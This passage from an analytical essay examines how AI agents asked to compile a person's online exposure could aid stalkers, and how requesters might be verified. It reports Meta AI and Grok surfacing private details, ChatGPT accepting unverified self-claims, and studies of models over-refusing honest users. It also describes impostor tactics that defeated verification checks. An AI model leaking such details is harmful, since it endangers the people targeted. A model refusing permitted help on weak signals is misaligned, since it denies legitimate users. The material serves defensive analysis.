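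A Florida case from the same spring went differently. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he had noted her hobbies and the places she often went, and described waiting for her in a gym's car park. OpenAI reviewed the conversation and reported him to the FBI, which led to his arrest. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, as *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (IBTimes UK, 2026) also reports.

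He, too, seems to have known where to find her without an agent's help. He also announced what he meant to do, which gave the company a reason to act. It would have had no such reason with a man who asked only for everything online about Dana Reyes.

Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* reports that by February 2026 the outlet had identified at least ten cases in which a chatbot fed a user's fixation on another person and abuse, harassment or stalking followed. The chatbot did not necessarily help the user find the victim in these cases.

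### Assistants that offered or compiled personal details

Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook and Instagram, supplied personal details in a case from September 2026. A mother in Utah had posted a video of herself singing in a car with one of her young daughters. The video showed the girl's face, but the mother had not named her in it and said she had not named her in any other post on the account. When the mother returned to the video on Facebook, Meta AI suggested that she ask it, "Who's the child passenger?"

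Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook*, reports that when she tapped on it, the answer named the girl in the video and her sister, who was not in it. The assistant then suggested more questions, including one about the daughters' ages. The answer to that question gave a timeline based on birthday posts and birth announcements, including a photograph of a newborn that the children's grandmother had shared. Most of this information seems to have come from relatives' posts over several years.

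This is the same kind of aggregation that revealed Dana's Thursday walk, but here nobody had asked for it. The mother had been careful. Her relatives had shared family news with their followers, and a grandmother who posts a birth announcement is not publishing a file on the child. The assistant combined the posts and attached the result to a video, which put the information in a setting that none of them had chosen.

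The product itself suggested these questions, which undermines the common assumption about safeguards that a person forms an intention and the agent then decides whether to help. A passer-by who would never have thought of identifying a child in a stranger's car needed only to tap a suggestion. The wording also suited a passer-by, since the question about ages referred to the mother by her first name. However, her screenshots don't show whether other viewers received the same suggestions, and Harrison Dupré's account describes a mother's alarm and doesn't involve an attacker.

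Other assistants have supplied personal details when users asked. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has disclosed people's home addresses. In a smaller example from Mireshghallah and Li's position paper, ChatGPT's deep-research mode found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. People use such details to answer the security questions that protect their accounts. Mireshghallah and Li say this could lead to account theft, but they do not report that it has.

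The evidence, including the prosecutions of Dadig and Florence, does not yet show an assistant giving an attacker a location that he lacked and then used. Stalkers have used chatbots for something other than searching, and assistants have found personal details that no stalker is known to have received.

### The Durham and Swansea report

The broadest study of these harms so far is *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott Rees and colleagues, 2026), a policy report from Durham and Swansea universities on how chatbots contribute to violence against women and girls. The researchers mapped the forms this abuse takes, examined chatbot companies' design choices and policies, and assessed whether existing law covers the harm.

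The researchers sort the abuse into four types: chatbot-driven, chatbot-enabled, chatbot-simulated and chatbot-normalising. They regard the chatbot-driven and chatbot-simulated types as new forms of harm. The simulated type includes role-play of rape, incest and child sexual abuse, which they found that chatbots allow with few safeguards. They also conclude that chatbots intensify stalking by giving what Swansea University's announcement calls "detailed and personalised guidance", and that this is likely to escalate offending.

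That conclusion goes beyond the kind of flattery Dadig described, because guidance can make a stalker more capable as well as more confident. But guidance on how to stalk someone is different from a report of where she is. A model trained to refuse to give such guidance could still report her location, because finding it looks like ordinary research. "Likely to escalate" is also a forecast. Classifying the kinds of abuse can show that something happens and help lawmakers see which laws fail to cover it, but it does not measure how many stalkers use chatbots or how much worse their behaviour becomes.

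McGlynn and colleagues list the lack of research among their main findings, but they still want governments to act now. Their proposals include a new AI Safety Act, a right for victims to sue, and a criminal offence of dangerously deploying a chatbot. McGlynn argues for speed because officials largely ignored early warnings about deepfakes and "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images, and the abuse then spread. This is a reasonable argument for taking precautions before anyone has good figures, but an agent's developer still needs those figures to decide how many honest requesters to turn away.

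### Strangers and people the victim knows

Most of the perpetrators in these cases had met their victims. Florence had been one woman's friend for almost 20 years. The men in the California and Florida cases were former boyfriends. Dadig knew many of his victims only slightly, from a gym or a single event.

Surveys of victims show a similar pattern. In a 2010 national survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about two thirds of women who had ever been stalked said that a current or former intimate partner had done it, and about 13 per cent named a stranger. Among men, about four in ten named a partner and about as many named an acquaintance. The survey predates AI chatbots, which might make it easier for strangers to fixate on someone. Even so, a safeguard designed mainly against strangers would miss most of the stalkers these women described.

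A former partner probably knows the subject's full name, date of birth, old addresses, relatives and line of work, so an agent that withholds those details protects her very little. He may not know what has changed since she left, such as her home, employer or surname. Florence's alerts tracked this kind of change. Dana's former partner would already have known most of the rest of her profile.

His knowledge also makes him hard to recognise, because he can describe Dana's life in convincing detail and name the street she used to live on. A stranger who had picked her out of a race photograph would struggle to do that, and so would many legitimate requesters, such as a process server.

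The Minnesota case is an exception to the pattern. The notebooks named dozens of public officials, and an address can be the main thing an attacker with a list like that is missing. The risk from a lookup therefore depends partly on what the attacker already knows, and an agent usually doesn't know what that is.

### What case reports cannot show

Researchers cannot tell from these cases how often a lookup leads to harm, because nobody has published the number of lookups by AI agents or the number that ended badly. The cases that become public are also unusual, since they led to an arrest, a lawsuit or a viral video. If a man finds his former partner's new street and only drives past it at night, there may never be any record of it.

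Investigators may also miss the evidence. Jeff Jockisch, a data-broker specialist, told The Record in an interview about the Minnesota shootings that brokers "get people killed every day" and claimed that the police don't look for the brokers' role. He gave no figures, and his company sells protection to executives, so the first claim needs better support. The second is plausible. Boelter left a handwritten list in his car, but an agent's search might be recorded only in an account that the police never think to request. Even Doe, who knew that her stalker was using ChatGPT, could not read his conversations.

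Agents may therefore be unsafe despite the shortage of confirmed cases, but chatbots did not necessarily cause the harm in every case that involved one. Florence had been stalking women for years before he built his chatbots. Dadig violated protection orders and moved to another city when gyms banned him, which suggests that a less agreeable chatbot might not have stopped him. It is unclear what either man would have done without the AI, and a court does not need to determine this to convict a stalker.

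Chat logs would show whether the user already had the address, whether the assistant supplied it, and what the user did next. Researchers could also survey victims about how the perpetrator found them, although many would not know. The documented cases show how severe the harm is when an attacker reaches his victim, but this further evidence is needed to estimate how likely any one request is to lead to that harm.

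## Judging the request from the conversation alone

When a request about Dana Reyes arrives, the agent can see what the requester typed, the account it came from and perhaps some earlier conversations. A formal check, such as a code sent to Dana's email address, may come later. Until then, the agent has to rely on evidence that is mostly easy for an attacker to fake. Researchers have also found that models use such evidence badly. In experiments, models refused honest people more often when those people explained themselves, obeyed people who had no authority, and gave safe or unsafe answers to the same request depending on its wording.

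### The evidence and what it costs to fake

| Evidence | Cost to a hostile stranger | Cost to a hostile partner |
|---|---|---|
| A claim to be the subject | Nothing | Nothing |
| An account in the subject's name | Nothing, where users choose their own display name | Nothing |
| A long, ordinary account history | Months of use, or a break-in | Little, if he can still open her account |
| A request for what a self-auditor would want | Nothing, if the agent reports everything | Nothing, if the agent reports everything |
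| A harmless purpose | Nothing | Nothing |
| No sign of fixation or conflict | Some self-control | Probably more self-control |

The account history is the only evidence that would take a stranger much effort to fake, but it does far less to rule out a partner. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) lists shared cloud accounts, shared phone plans and known passwords among the means abusive partners use. If a man typed a request on Dana's old laptop while it was still signed in as her, the request would appear under her name, with years of her conversations in the account history.

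The details a message asks for can help the agent judge who sent it. Dana wants to know which sites show her address and how to get it taken down, so a message asking only for her current address would be odd coming from her. Her former partner, posing as her, can avoid that mistake by asking for everything and ignoring what he doesn't need. But if he asks for a list of sites, as Dana would, and the agent sends only the list, the reply won't give him her address.

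A user can invent a purpose as easily as a name, unless the purpose includes something an outsider could confirm, such as a court case number. Signs of fixation or conflict can indicate danger, and a threat against Dana is strong evidence of it. The absence of such signs proves little, because a user who means harm can write politely and leave the threat out.

### What a free claim is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change the odds that a request is genuine. It multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how common the evidence is among genuine requesters divided by how common it is among hostile ones. Evidence that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

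All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent receives 920 requests for exposure audits. The subjects themselves send 900, hostile strangers send 12 and hostile partners or former partners send 8. (This leaves out advocates, process servers and other third parties.) Before the agent reads anything, the odds that a request is genuine are 900 to 20, or 45 to 1. Now suppose that 95 per cent of the subjects and 90 per cent of the hostile requesters say "this is me". For a request that includes the claim:

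odds after = 45 × (0.95 ÷ 0.90) = 47.5 to 1

The claim raises the probability that the request is genuine only from about 97.8 to 97.9 per cent, because 18 of the 20 hostile requesters also make it. Whether the agent can accept the remaining risk depends on how much harm a report could do, which the agent considers when deciding what to release.

The claim would be worth more if fewer attackers made it. The next table keeps the same invented population and changes only that share.

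| Share of hostile requesters who say "this is me" | Subjects making the claim | Hostile requesters making it | Odds that a claimant is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 855 | 6 | 142.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 855 | 18 | 47.5 to 1 |
| 100% | 855 | 20 | 42.75 to 1 |

In the first row the claim is quite good evidence, and a developer who saw those figures might reasonably train an agent to rely on it. But this gives attackers a reason to make the claim, and they can learn that it works from a single successful attempt or from someone else's account of one. Honest requesters have no similar reason to change what they write, so the claim becomes almost worthless as the share of attackers making it rises. In the last row it is slight evidence that the requester is an attacker, because every attacker makes it and a few subjects don't think to.

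Requiring the claim would not help either. At the 90 per cent rate, 45 subjects and two attackers leave it out. An agent that refused all 47 would turn away 45 honest people to stop two attackers, who could immediately ask again with the claim included.

Kanary's *We Doxxed Our Own Teammate Using ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT complied when a user claimed, without proof, to be searching for their own information. The only evidence is a July 2026 test on one consenting employee by Kanary, a company that sells the removal of personal data.

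Under Bayes' rule, an agent can combine several weak signals into a strong one by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if the signals occur independently within each group. Among impostors they don't, because a single decision to pose as the user produces all of them. A man posing as Dana will claim to be her, put her name on the account and say that he wants the results taken down. An agent that treats these as three separate reasons for trust will overestimate the evidence that he is Dana.

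Knowledge of the subject's past is better at ruling out strangers. If every subject and every partner mentioned a correct former address, and no stranger could, the odds would rise to 900 to 8, or 112.5 to 1. But those eight people would all be partners or former partners.

### Experiments on claimed authority and purpose

A model that had learned how often attackers lie might treat a user's claim to be entitled to help as a bad sign. Something like this seems to have happened in computer security. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students were all entitled to the help they wanted. The models refused 21.8 per cent of the requests in which students mentioned this, for instance by saying that they were on the defending team,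 and 11.6 per cent of the others.

Students may have explained themselves more when the task looked dangerous, which would account for some of the gap. But when the researchers removed the explanation and kept the task, refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. Explanations fared worst in requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload". The models refused half of those requests when they included an explanation and 28.7 per cent when they did not.

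Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate statements of authorisation with attempts to get round their safeguards. That association might be accurate for a chatbot's traffic as a whole. The competition data cannot show whether it is, because they contain no attackers. They show only how it affects honest users. The three models also date from 2024. Still, the finding is a problem for self-audits, because an honest person is likely to volunteer an explanation such as "I am checking my own exposure".

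Models have made the opposite mistake in hiring. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four models that screened job applicants under rules about who could change the criteria. When nothing in the prompt marked who was speaking, the models obeyed 65 per cent of the time when an unauthorised user told them to drop a required qualification and shortlist the candidate. They complied much more often with a user who had a valid identifier than with an ordinary user. So the models could make some use of identity information when the system provided it in a recognisable form.

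Models also struggle to handle the purpose of a request consistently. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of requests, each containing a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and tested 20 models on them. Privacy was one of the two areas in which models were least likely to answer all three versions safely. Answers to the ambiguous privacy requests also scored low for usefulness, so the lapses in safety did not make the models much more helpful.

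The researchers then tried five wordings of each ambiguous request. On average, a model answered all five safely in 53 per cent of the sets and all five unsafely in 21 per cent. In another 25 per cent, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording. An attacker who is refused can easily rephrase the request, so in practice these mixed sets are closer to failures than to partial successes.

Better judgement would prevent only some of the unsafe answers to ambiguous requests. Uppaal and colleagues asked each model what kind of answer would be appropriate for the ambiguous requests it had answered unsafely. Some models chose an unrestricted answer, which means they had missed the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though they had not given one. The requests were synthetic single messages without web search, and another model graded the answers.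 Its harm scores differed most from people's on the ambiguous requests, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

### Stalkerware, parental controls and consent

A request's purpose matters as much in questions about technology-facilitated abuse as it does in an exposure audit. In a study presented at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Prakash and colleagues collected questions about the use of phones, accounts and other devices to monitor, harass or control an intimate partner. Their final set of 193 questions came from research papers and two public forums, and included 139 that a survivor might ask. The researchers classed the other 54 as potentially adversarial because they seemed to come from someone planning abuse, such as a person looking for spyware that worked on a recent phone.

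The team put the questions to two general-purpose chatbots, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two built for survivors of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee. Two researchers rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and safety. They rated GPT-4o on all 193 questions and the other three on 49, six of which were adversarial.

The raters assessed 268 answers to the survivors' questions and found at least one fault in 86 per cent of them. They judged 54 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 74 per cent of Aimee's to be unsafe. Many of the unsafe answers did not warn that changing a password or removing an app could alert the abuser and make things worse.

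On the adversarial questions, all four chatbots gave answers that could help an abuser. Ruth and Aimee each answered about four of the six questions, but six is too few for a reliable rate.

The setup makes this result more relevant to self-audits than it first appears. The researchers wanted the chatbots to put survivors' safety first, so they added a standard introduction to every question. For GPT-4o and Claude, it presented the user as a victim of partner abuse. For Ruth, it stated that the devices in question belonged to the user. The adversarial questions had the same introductions, so a would-be abuser's question came with a claim to be a victim or to own the devices. An abuser who had learned that such a claim works would send the same kind of message. The study has no comparison without the introductions, so their effect is unknown.

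Prakash and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to dual-use software. Stalkerware, which secretly monitors someone's phone, has much the same functions as parental controls, and the researchers say the difference lies mainly in intent, consent, legitimacy and power. The chatbots often recommended parental-control software as if its presence in an app store made it legitimate, even though someone can install it on an adult partner's phone without her agreement. An agent that treats exposure audits as legitimate because privacy guides recommend them would be making the same mistake, since a recommendation doesn't show that the person being audited has consented.

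The researchers also surveyed 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse. Each rated five answers on how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be. Most felt at least somewhat confident. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the answers that the experts considered faultless and the rest, although there were only 22 faultless answers. Participants mentioned fear of retaliation 72 times in their comments. One expected that getting a separate phone plan would lead to an argument about why they wanted it.

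Because of that fear, a survivor whose partner can read her conversations may leave out the background that would make her request convincing. She may send only a bare question, as Dana's former partner would, and delete it afterwards.

### Hostility that people reveal

Some people with abusive aims do not hide them. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) studied a decade of posts from a public forum about stalking. They extracted questions about technology-facilitated abuse, of which 2,797 came from victims and 242 reflected abusive intent. Two researchers who independently labelled a sample agreed closely on which was which, with a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. An automated classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1 on 100 posts it had not seen.

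These results come from favourable conditions. The posts told stories, often at length, and their writers had little reason to disguise themselves because the forum was not deciding whether to give them an address. Any abuser who posed convincingly as a victim would be counted among the 2,797. The ratio of nearly 12 victims to one abuser is therefore not a reliable estimate for the forum or for an agent that receives one-line requests, and it cannot replace the invented 45 to 1.

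Open hostility is still worth acting on, because few other signals in a conversation let an agent refuse hostile requesters with so little harm to honest ones. The Florida man who told ChatGPT that he meant to kill his former girlfriend gave OpenAI enough to report him. In the invented population, if six of the 20 hostile requesters revealed their hostility and no subject appeared hostile, refusing those six would raise the odds in favor of the remaining requesters from 45 to 1 to about 64 to 1.

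An agent should also be more careful when a request mentions a relationship, because many stalkers are partners or former partners. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, found the reverse in a related task. In December 2025 they asked six chatbots to write messages in which a man justifies abuse such as tracking or threatening a woman. Four refused less than 1 per cent of the time.

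The other two, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused most of the requests. The researchers then gave the systems 300 pairs of requests that were identical except that one called the woman a wife, fiancée, girlfriend or partner and the other called her a stranger or slight acquaintance. The intimate label made one of the two stricter systems fail to refuse 4.4 times as often and the other 10.8 times as often.

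Lyu and colleagues chose these pairs partly from situations in which the systems had already failed, so the multiples do not describe ordinary use. Claude failed to refuse only 3.4 per cent of the prompts in the balanced set. Writing an excuse for abuse is also a different task from finding an address. But if the same leniency carried over to lookups, an agent would be most lenient when a user mentioned "my wife" or "my girlfriend", although those words ought to prompt it to ask whether she knows about the search.

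### Honest people who look suspicious

A frightened person and a fixated one can write similar messages. Both may keep returning to the same name, insist that the matter is urgent and describe past conflict in detail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of the 20 hostile requesters and 90 of the 900 subjects sound agitated. Agitation is then five times as common among hostile requesters, but an agent that refused everyone who sounded agitated would turn away nine honest people for every attacker it stopped. The 90 subjects it refused would probably include many of the people with the most urgent reason for an audit, and the ten calmer attackers would still get their reports.

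*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) shows that a little personal background can change whether an agent refuses a task. Yildirim gave agents harmless tasks in three versions. The first had no personal background, the second added a few lines about the user's job and hobbies, and the third also included the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8 per cent of the tasks in the first version, 38.1 per cent in the second and 46.0 per cent in the third.

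More than half of that increase came from the job and hobbies, so stigma cannot be the whole explanation. Some other models barely changed, and across the study the added effect of the disclosure was modest and not always statistically significant. Even so, none of this background made the tasks more dangerous. A subject who explains that the harassment has made her ill could get more refusals for a reason unrelated to whether she is the subject.

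Language and education have had similar effects. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions preceded by short descriptions of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11 per cent of the questions when the description suggested a less educated, non-native speaker of English, and 3.61 per cent with no description. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such rise in refusals. Trivial details about the user can also affect refusals. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), ChatGPT refused simulated supporters of one American football team more often than supporters of another.

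Newer models may be less sensitive to who seems to be asking. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 openly released models with 15 social identities and concluded that earlier work had probably overestimated the effect of identity. The choice of model and task mattered more, and identity mattered less as models became more capable. The trend was uneven, since the Gemma 2 models refused harmless tasks more often than the first Gemma models. The study also told the models to adopt the identities themselves, which is different from telling them about a user's identity. Its results are a good reason not to apply the 2024 figures to current agents, but they do not rule out bias in a lookup.

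Developers could easily miss such a bias. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes how tests for bias in the content of answers discard refusals before scoring. If an agent produced equally good reports for everyone it helped but refused one group twice as often, comparing the reports would not reveal the bias.

Names are a particular hazard in exposure audits because an agent may compare the name on the account with the name in the request, and the two can differ for many innocent reasons. People marry, divorce, transition, use nicknames, or have names with several accepted English spellings. If Dana changed her surname after she left, her account would show the new name while she searched for traces of the old one.

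Account history can also mislead. Prakash and colleagues wanted the chatbots to recommend protective steps such as opening a new email account and using a prepaid or borrowed device that the abuser cannot monitor. A survivor who follows that advice will contact the agent from an account with no history, and a former partner who still has her password can use her old account, which may have years of history.

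## Verifying who is asking

A formal check can stop impostors whom an agent would not detect from the conversation alone. But the common checks work much better against strangers than against former partners, and most of them don't show what a requester will do with the report. Companies that sold lookups before AI agents existed had the same difficulty. In the best-known American case about their duties, the customer had given his own name.

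### *Remsburg v. Docusearch*

On 29 July 1999, a New Hampshire man named Liam Youens asked Docusearch, an internet investigation service, for Amy Boyer's date of birth. Over the next six weeks he also ordered her social security number and her home and workplace addresses. He paid $204 in total, after one refund. On 15 October he drove to her workplace, shot her dead as she left, and killed himself.

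Youens had given Docusearch his name, address and phone number, and he paid by credit card. One of the owners phoned him on the first day but later could not remember why, and supposed it was to verify the order. Nothing in the court's account suggests that anyone asked Youens why he wanted the information. Police later learned that he kept a website with references to stalking and killing Boyer. Docusearch might have found the site if it had researched Youens as thoroughly as it researched Boyer.

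Boyer's mother, Helen Remsburg, sued Docusearch in federal court. Her claims included wrongful death, invasion of privacy and breaches of credit-reporting and consumer-protection law (*Remsburg v. Docusearch et al*, 2002). The federal judge asked the New Hampshire Supreme Court five questions of state law, which Justice Dalianis answered for the court in *Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch* (2003).

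The court first considered whether a broker owes a duty to the person whose details it sells. Private citizens generally have no duty to protect others from criminals, because it would be unfair to hold them responsible for crimes they had no reason to expect. But the court recognised an exception for people whose own conduct creates an unreasonable risk of crime, and it found that stalking and identity theft were foreseeable results of selling personal information. An investigator or broker must therefore take reasonable care when disclosing someone's details to a client, especially if the seller doesn't know the client or the client's purpose.

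The court did not describe what reasonable care would involve or decide whether Docusearch had failed to take it. Its ruling covers only one state's law and only investigators and brokers who sell information. A company that charges a subscription for an agent that compiles profiles does something similar, but a court would have to extend the duty to cover that company.

The court rejected one of the privacy claims. Anyone could watch Boyer arrive at work, so her work address was not private and obtaining it did not intrude on her seclusion. The duty of care still covered the sale of her details. This bears on the objection that an agent only repeats public information, because public information can still be dangerous to give to a particular person.

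Youens did not pretend to be anyone else, so confirming his identity would not have saved Boyer. It would only have shown that he was asking about another person. To stop him, Docusearch would have had to ask for Boyer's consent or for a purpose it could check.

### Control of an email address, phone or domain

The easiest useful check is proof of control, in which a person shows that they can use an account, for example by entering a code sent to an email address. Have I Been Pwned, a service that lists the data breaches an email address appears in, uses this check, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Anyone can search for any address in most breaches. The service classes 87 breaches as sensitive, including that of the affairs site Ashley Madison, because people could be hurt if others found out they were in one. It shows those results only to a user who has signed in through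 an email sent to the address. Breach alerts also go only to the address they concern, so a user cannot monitor someone else's.

Sending a code works well for breach checks because the code and the results concern the same address, but an exposure audit usually starts from a name. If the agent sent a code to whatever address the requester supplied, Dana's former partner could open a new account in her name and enter the code. The agent would need to choose an address that an independent page, such as a staff page at Dana's workplace, already connects with her.

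The check is free and takes Dana about a minute. It would also suit someone who writes under a pseudonym, who can prove that she controls the account but has no passport in that name. It excludes people who have lost access to their old accounts. For example, the only address for Dana on the web may belong to an employer she has left. If she opened a new account to get away from her former partner, she probably hasn't published that address.

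An email check fails if someone else can read the mailbox, such as a former partner who still has the password. Strangers can sometimes get in too. *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020) points out that because people reuse passwords, a breach at one service can expose an email account at another. Codes sent by text message have a similar weakness, since a thief may persuade a phone company to move the number to a new device.

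NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard for verifying identity, recommends checking whether a phone number has recently moved and how old an account is. These checks help against thieves, but they would count against a woman who has just replaced her phone and email account because her former partner had access to both.

Checking who controls a domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign, is mostly useful when the requester is an organisation. Have I Been Pwned verifies that a person has authority over a company's domain before letting them retrieve all the breached addresses there. A corporate security team could pass the same check before asking an agent to audit the company's staff. Passing would show that the team runs the company's email, but not that the employees agreed to a search of their private lives.

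### Matching known facts

Another approach is to ask for facts that the subject should know. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) has rules for how businesses verify someone who has no account with them and asks what data they hold about her. If she asks only for the categories of data, the business needs a "reasonable degree of certainty" about who she is, which may mean matching two details she gives against its records. If she asks for the data itself, the business needs a "reasonably high" degree, which may mean matching three details and having her sign a declaration under penalty of perjury. If the business cannot verify her, it must refuse to release the data itself.

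The two-point and three-point matches are examples of how to meet the standard. The check should be stricter when the data are more sensitive, when releasing them wrongly would do more harm, and when criminals are more likely to want them. A current home address would rank high on all three counts. But a business is not allowed to demand any proof of identity from someone who only wants it to stop selling her data, which makes sense because opting Dana out would benefit her even if an impostor made the request.

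The rules also limit the burden on honest people. A business may not charge for the check. It should first use details it already holds, and it must delete any new information it collects for the check as soon as practical. However, *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how 250 data brokers registered in California handled requests, found that 43 per cent made it impossible for people to exercise all their privacy rights, and 64 per cent added substantial friction, for instance by making people enter the same details on several forms.

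Matching works less well for an AI agent than for a retailer. California suggests that a retailer could ask a customer what she recently bought, which the retailer knows and most strangers don't. An agent that searches the public web has no such private record. If it asks for Dana's last employer, a stranger can look up the answer, and if it asks for something nobody has published, it can't check the answer. Dana's former partner could answer either question from memory.

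The check can also reject the real subject when the records are wrong. If a people-search site has confused Dana with someone else, her true answers will not match. A signed declaration adds little certainty, since an impostor can sign it as easily as Dana can. It may still deter some impostors, and it could later support a prosecution.

NIST forbids providers from using knowledge-based verification to link a person to an identity. California still accepts it, perhaps because many businesses hold data about people who have never opened an account and can't easily be recognised another way. An agent's developer has less justification for relying on it.

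### Access requests sent by impostors

Researchers have posed as other people to test how organisations apply these checks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Such a request resembles an exposure audit because an impostor can send the same letter as the subject.

In *GDPArrrrr*, Pavur and Knerr (2019) sent this letter to about 150 organisations. Knerr agreed to be the victim, and Pavur played an attacker starting with only her name, phone numbers and email addresses that he could find or guess. He wrote from a new email account in her name. To discourage demands for identification, he offered in the letter to provide documents only through a secure online portal, which many smaller organisations don't have.

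Slightly more than half of the organisations held data about Knerr. Of those, about a quarter sent sensitive information without checking who was asking. A further 15 per cent asked for a form of proof, such as a signed statement, that the researchers thought an attacker could easily steal or forge. About 40 per cent asked for proof that this attacker could not provide, most often an email from the registered address or a login to the account. About 3 per cent misread the letter as a deletion request and deleted her account, also without checking who was asking.

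Pavur obtained more than 60 items of personal data, and he and Knerr rated about 15 per cent of them as highly sensitive. The data included Knerr's full US social security number and ten digits of a payment card, pieced together from several organisations. A threat-intelligence firm that Knerr had never heard of sent passwords from old breaches, some of which still worked on at least ten of her accounts, including an online bank.

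Pavur sent the requests in two waves of 75, making the second wave more convincing by adding details obtained from the first. An attacker could use this method to pass identity checks based on personal facts, since a home address from one careless company can help answer another company's questions. Pavur and Knerr warn that even very detailed knowledge about a person is poor proof of identity.

Some organisations started with a strong check and then abandoned it. A large online gaming company asked Pavur to log in, but sent the data anyway when he wrote that he had forgotten the password. A British rail operator first asked for a copy of a passport, then accepted a postmarked envelope. An agent that decides when to waive a check could be persuaded in the same way. It would be safer for separate software to run the check and withhold the report until the requester passed, because the requester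 could not talk that software into waiving it.

The percentages come from a small, informal sample. The experiment had one subject, whom the attacker knew, and the researchers chose well-known organisations, mostly British and American. The attacker was also weaker than many real ones, because Pavur and Knerr did not forge identity documents or break into email accounts.

*Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR 'Right of Access'* (Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues, 2019) also reports that researchers obtained other people's data from 15 of 55 organisations. A submission on the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* describes how, to persuade organisations in such an experiment, researchers edited a picture of an identity card and censored its national register number. They also sent emails that appeared to come from the subject's own address,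 and claimed that an account had been hacked and they urgently needed help.

In the 2020 experiment on access requests, 19 organisations gave data to an impostor without any check, though at least ten of them had noticed that the sender's email address was not the one on file. Of the other organisations, ten insisted on a message from the address on file, six asked for an identity document, and five sent a confirmation email to the address on file and took no further steps.

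The researchers in the submission had told each vulnerable organisation how to fix its process. Di Martino, Meers and colleagues later re-tested organisations to see whether such warnings had worked, in *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR 'Right Of Access' Policies* (2022). According to the submission, most had not improved. There is also little agreement on what a proper check is. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on privacy laws, found that estimates of the share of organisations using national identity cards to verify these requests ranged from 10 to 71 per cent. Estimates for use of the subject's email account ranged from 15 to 31 per cent.

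These studies concern staff at companies that hold private files, not AI agents. But they show that a check can fail because someone skips it or accepts a weaker substitute, even when sending a simple code to the right address would have stopped the impostor.

### Identity proofing

Identity proofing matches a living person to official evidence of identity, for example by comparing a live face image with a passport. NIST's guidelines divide the process into three steps. Resolution collects just enough information to single out one person. Validation confirms that the evidence is genuine and that its details agree with a reliable source, such as the agency that issued it. Verification links the evidence to the person presenting it. The guidelines also set three levels of assurance.

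| Level | Evidence | Link to the applicant | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One item of at least "fair" strength | A returned code, an account login or a face comparison | Remote or in person |
| 2 | One "superior" item, two "strong" items, or one strong and one fair | The same kinds of link, with stricter rules for stronger evidence | Remote or in person |
| 3 | The same as level 2 | A face or other biometric comparison, with a sample kept on file | In person or at a supervised kiosk |

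Strong evidence includes a face image or other biometric, and comes from an issuer that follows written procedures under regular oversight. Superior evidence also contains digitally signed data that software can check, such as the data on a passport chip. Both prove much more than a password. A former partner who knows everything about Dana still can't match her face, so of the remote checks described here, a live comparison with her passport photograph would be the hardest for him to pass alone.

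This takes Dana more effort than entering a code and requires her to give up more privacy. She needs a document and usually a phone with a camera, and the provider has to pay for the technology or the staff. The check excludes people who have no suitable documents, including someone whose abusive partner has kept her passport. It can also delay people whose name or appearance no longer matches their papers. NIST recommends that providers let another person vouch for such applicants, once that person has proved their own identity to at least the same level. Dana's advocate could vouch for her.

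Attackers can get past the check in several ways. The experiments on access requests showed that an edited picture of an identity card could be enough when nobody examined it properly. NIST's rules for remote video sessions require protection against altered or injected video, which matters more as AI-made faces improve. Governments are a special problem because they issue the documents, so a state could impersonate a dissident by printing a genuine passport in her name. *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) warns that corrupt or authoritarian states could use access requests to spy on dissidents.

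NIST also allows a provider to mail a code to an applicant's home instead of checking her face. It considers this a reasonable defense against large-scale fraud, because letters slow attackers down, but warns that family members and close associates can intercept them.

Even the safeguard against impersonation can put Dana at risk. After successful proofing, the provider must notify the applicant at an address it has confirmed, and at the higher levels NIST recommends sending the notice to the applicant's postal address. The notice would warn Dana if someone had impersonated her. But if her driving licence still shows the home she left, her former partner could receive the letter and learn that she has just proved her identity to somebody.

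### People acting for the subject

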